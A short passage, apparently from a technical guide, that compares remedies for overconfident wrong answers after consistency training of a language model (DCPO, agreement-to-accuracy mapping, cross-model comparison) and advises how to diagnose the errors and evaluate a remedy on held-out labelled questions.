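| DCPO | For every training question | Can lower stated confidence | More complex training |
| Mapping agreement to accuracy | For the conversion table | Same stated confidence as for unanimous right answers | Ten samples per training question |
| Comparison with other models | None in use | Flags them if the other models differ | Running several models |

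The transition table helps the developer choose a response. If most new confident errors are on questions the model answered hesitantly before training, a filter, CSR or a heavier penalty targets the right questions. If the largest group is questions the model already got confidently wrong before training, only stated confidence or another model can give a warning, unless the developer corrects the answers.

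Most of these methods need thousands of correct answers, and developers often choose consistency training to avoid collecting them. A developer who has only a few hundred is better off keeping them for testing and using a filter or other models as the remedy. After any remedy, the developer needs to compare the new model with the original in the same way, on labelled questions that the remedy has not used.
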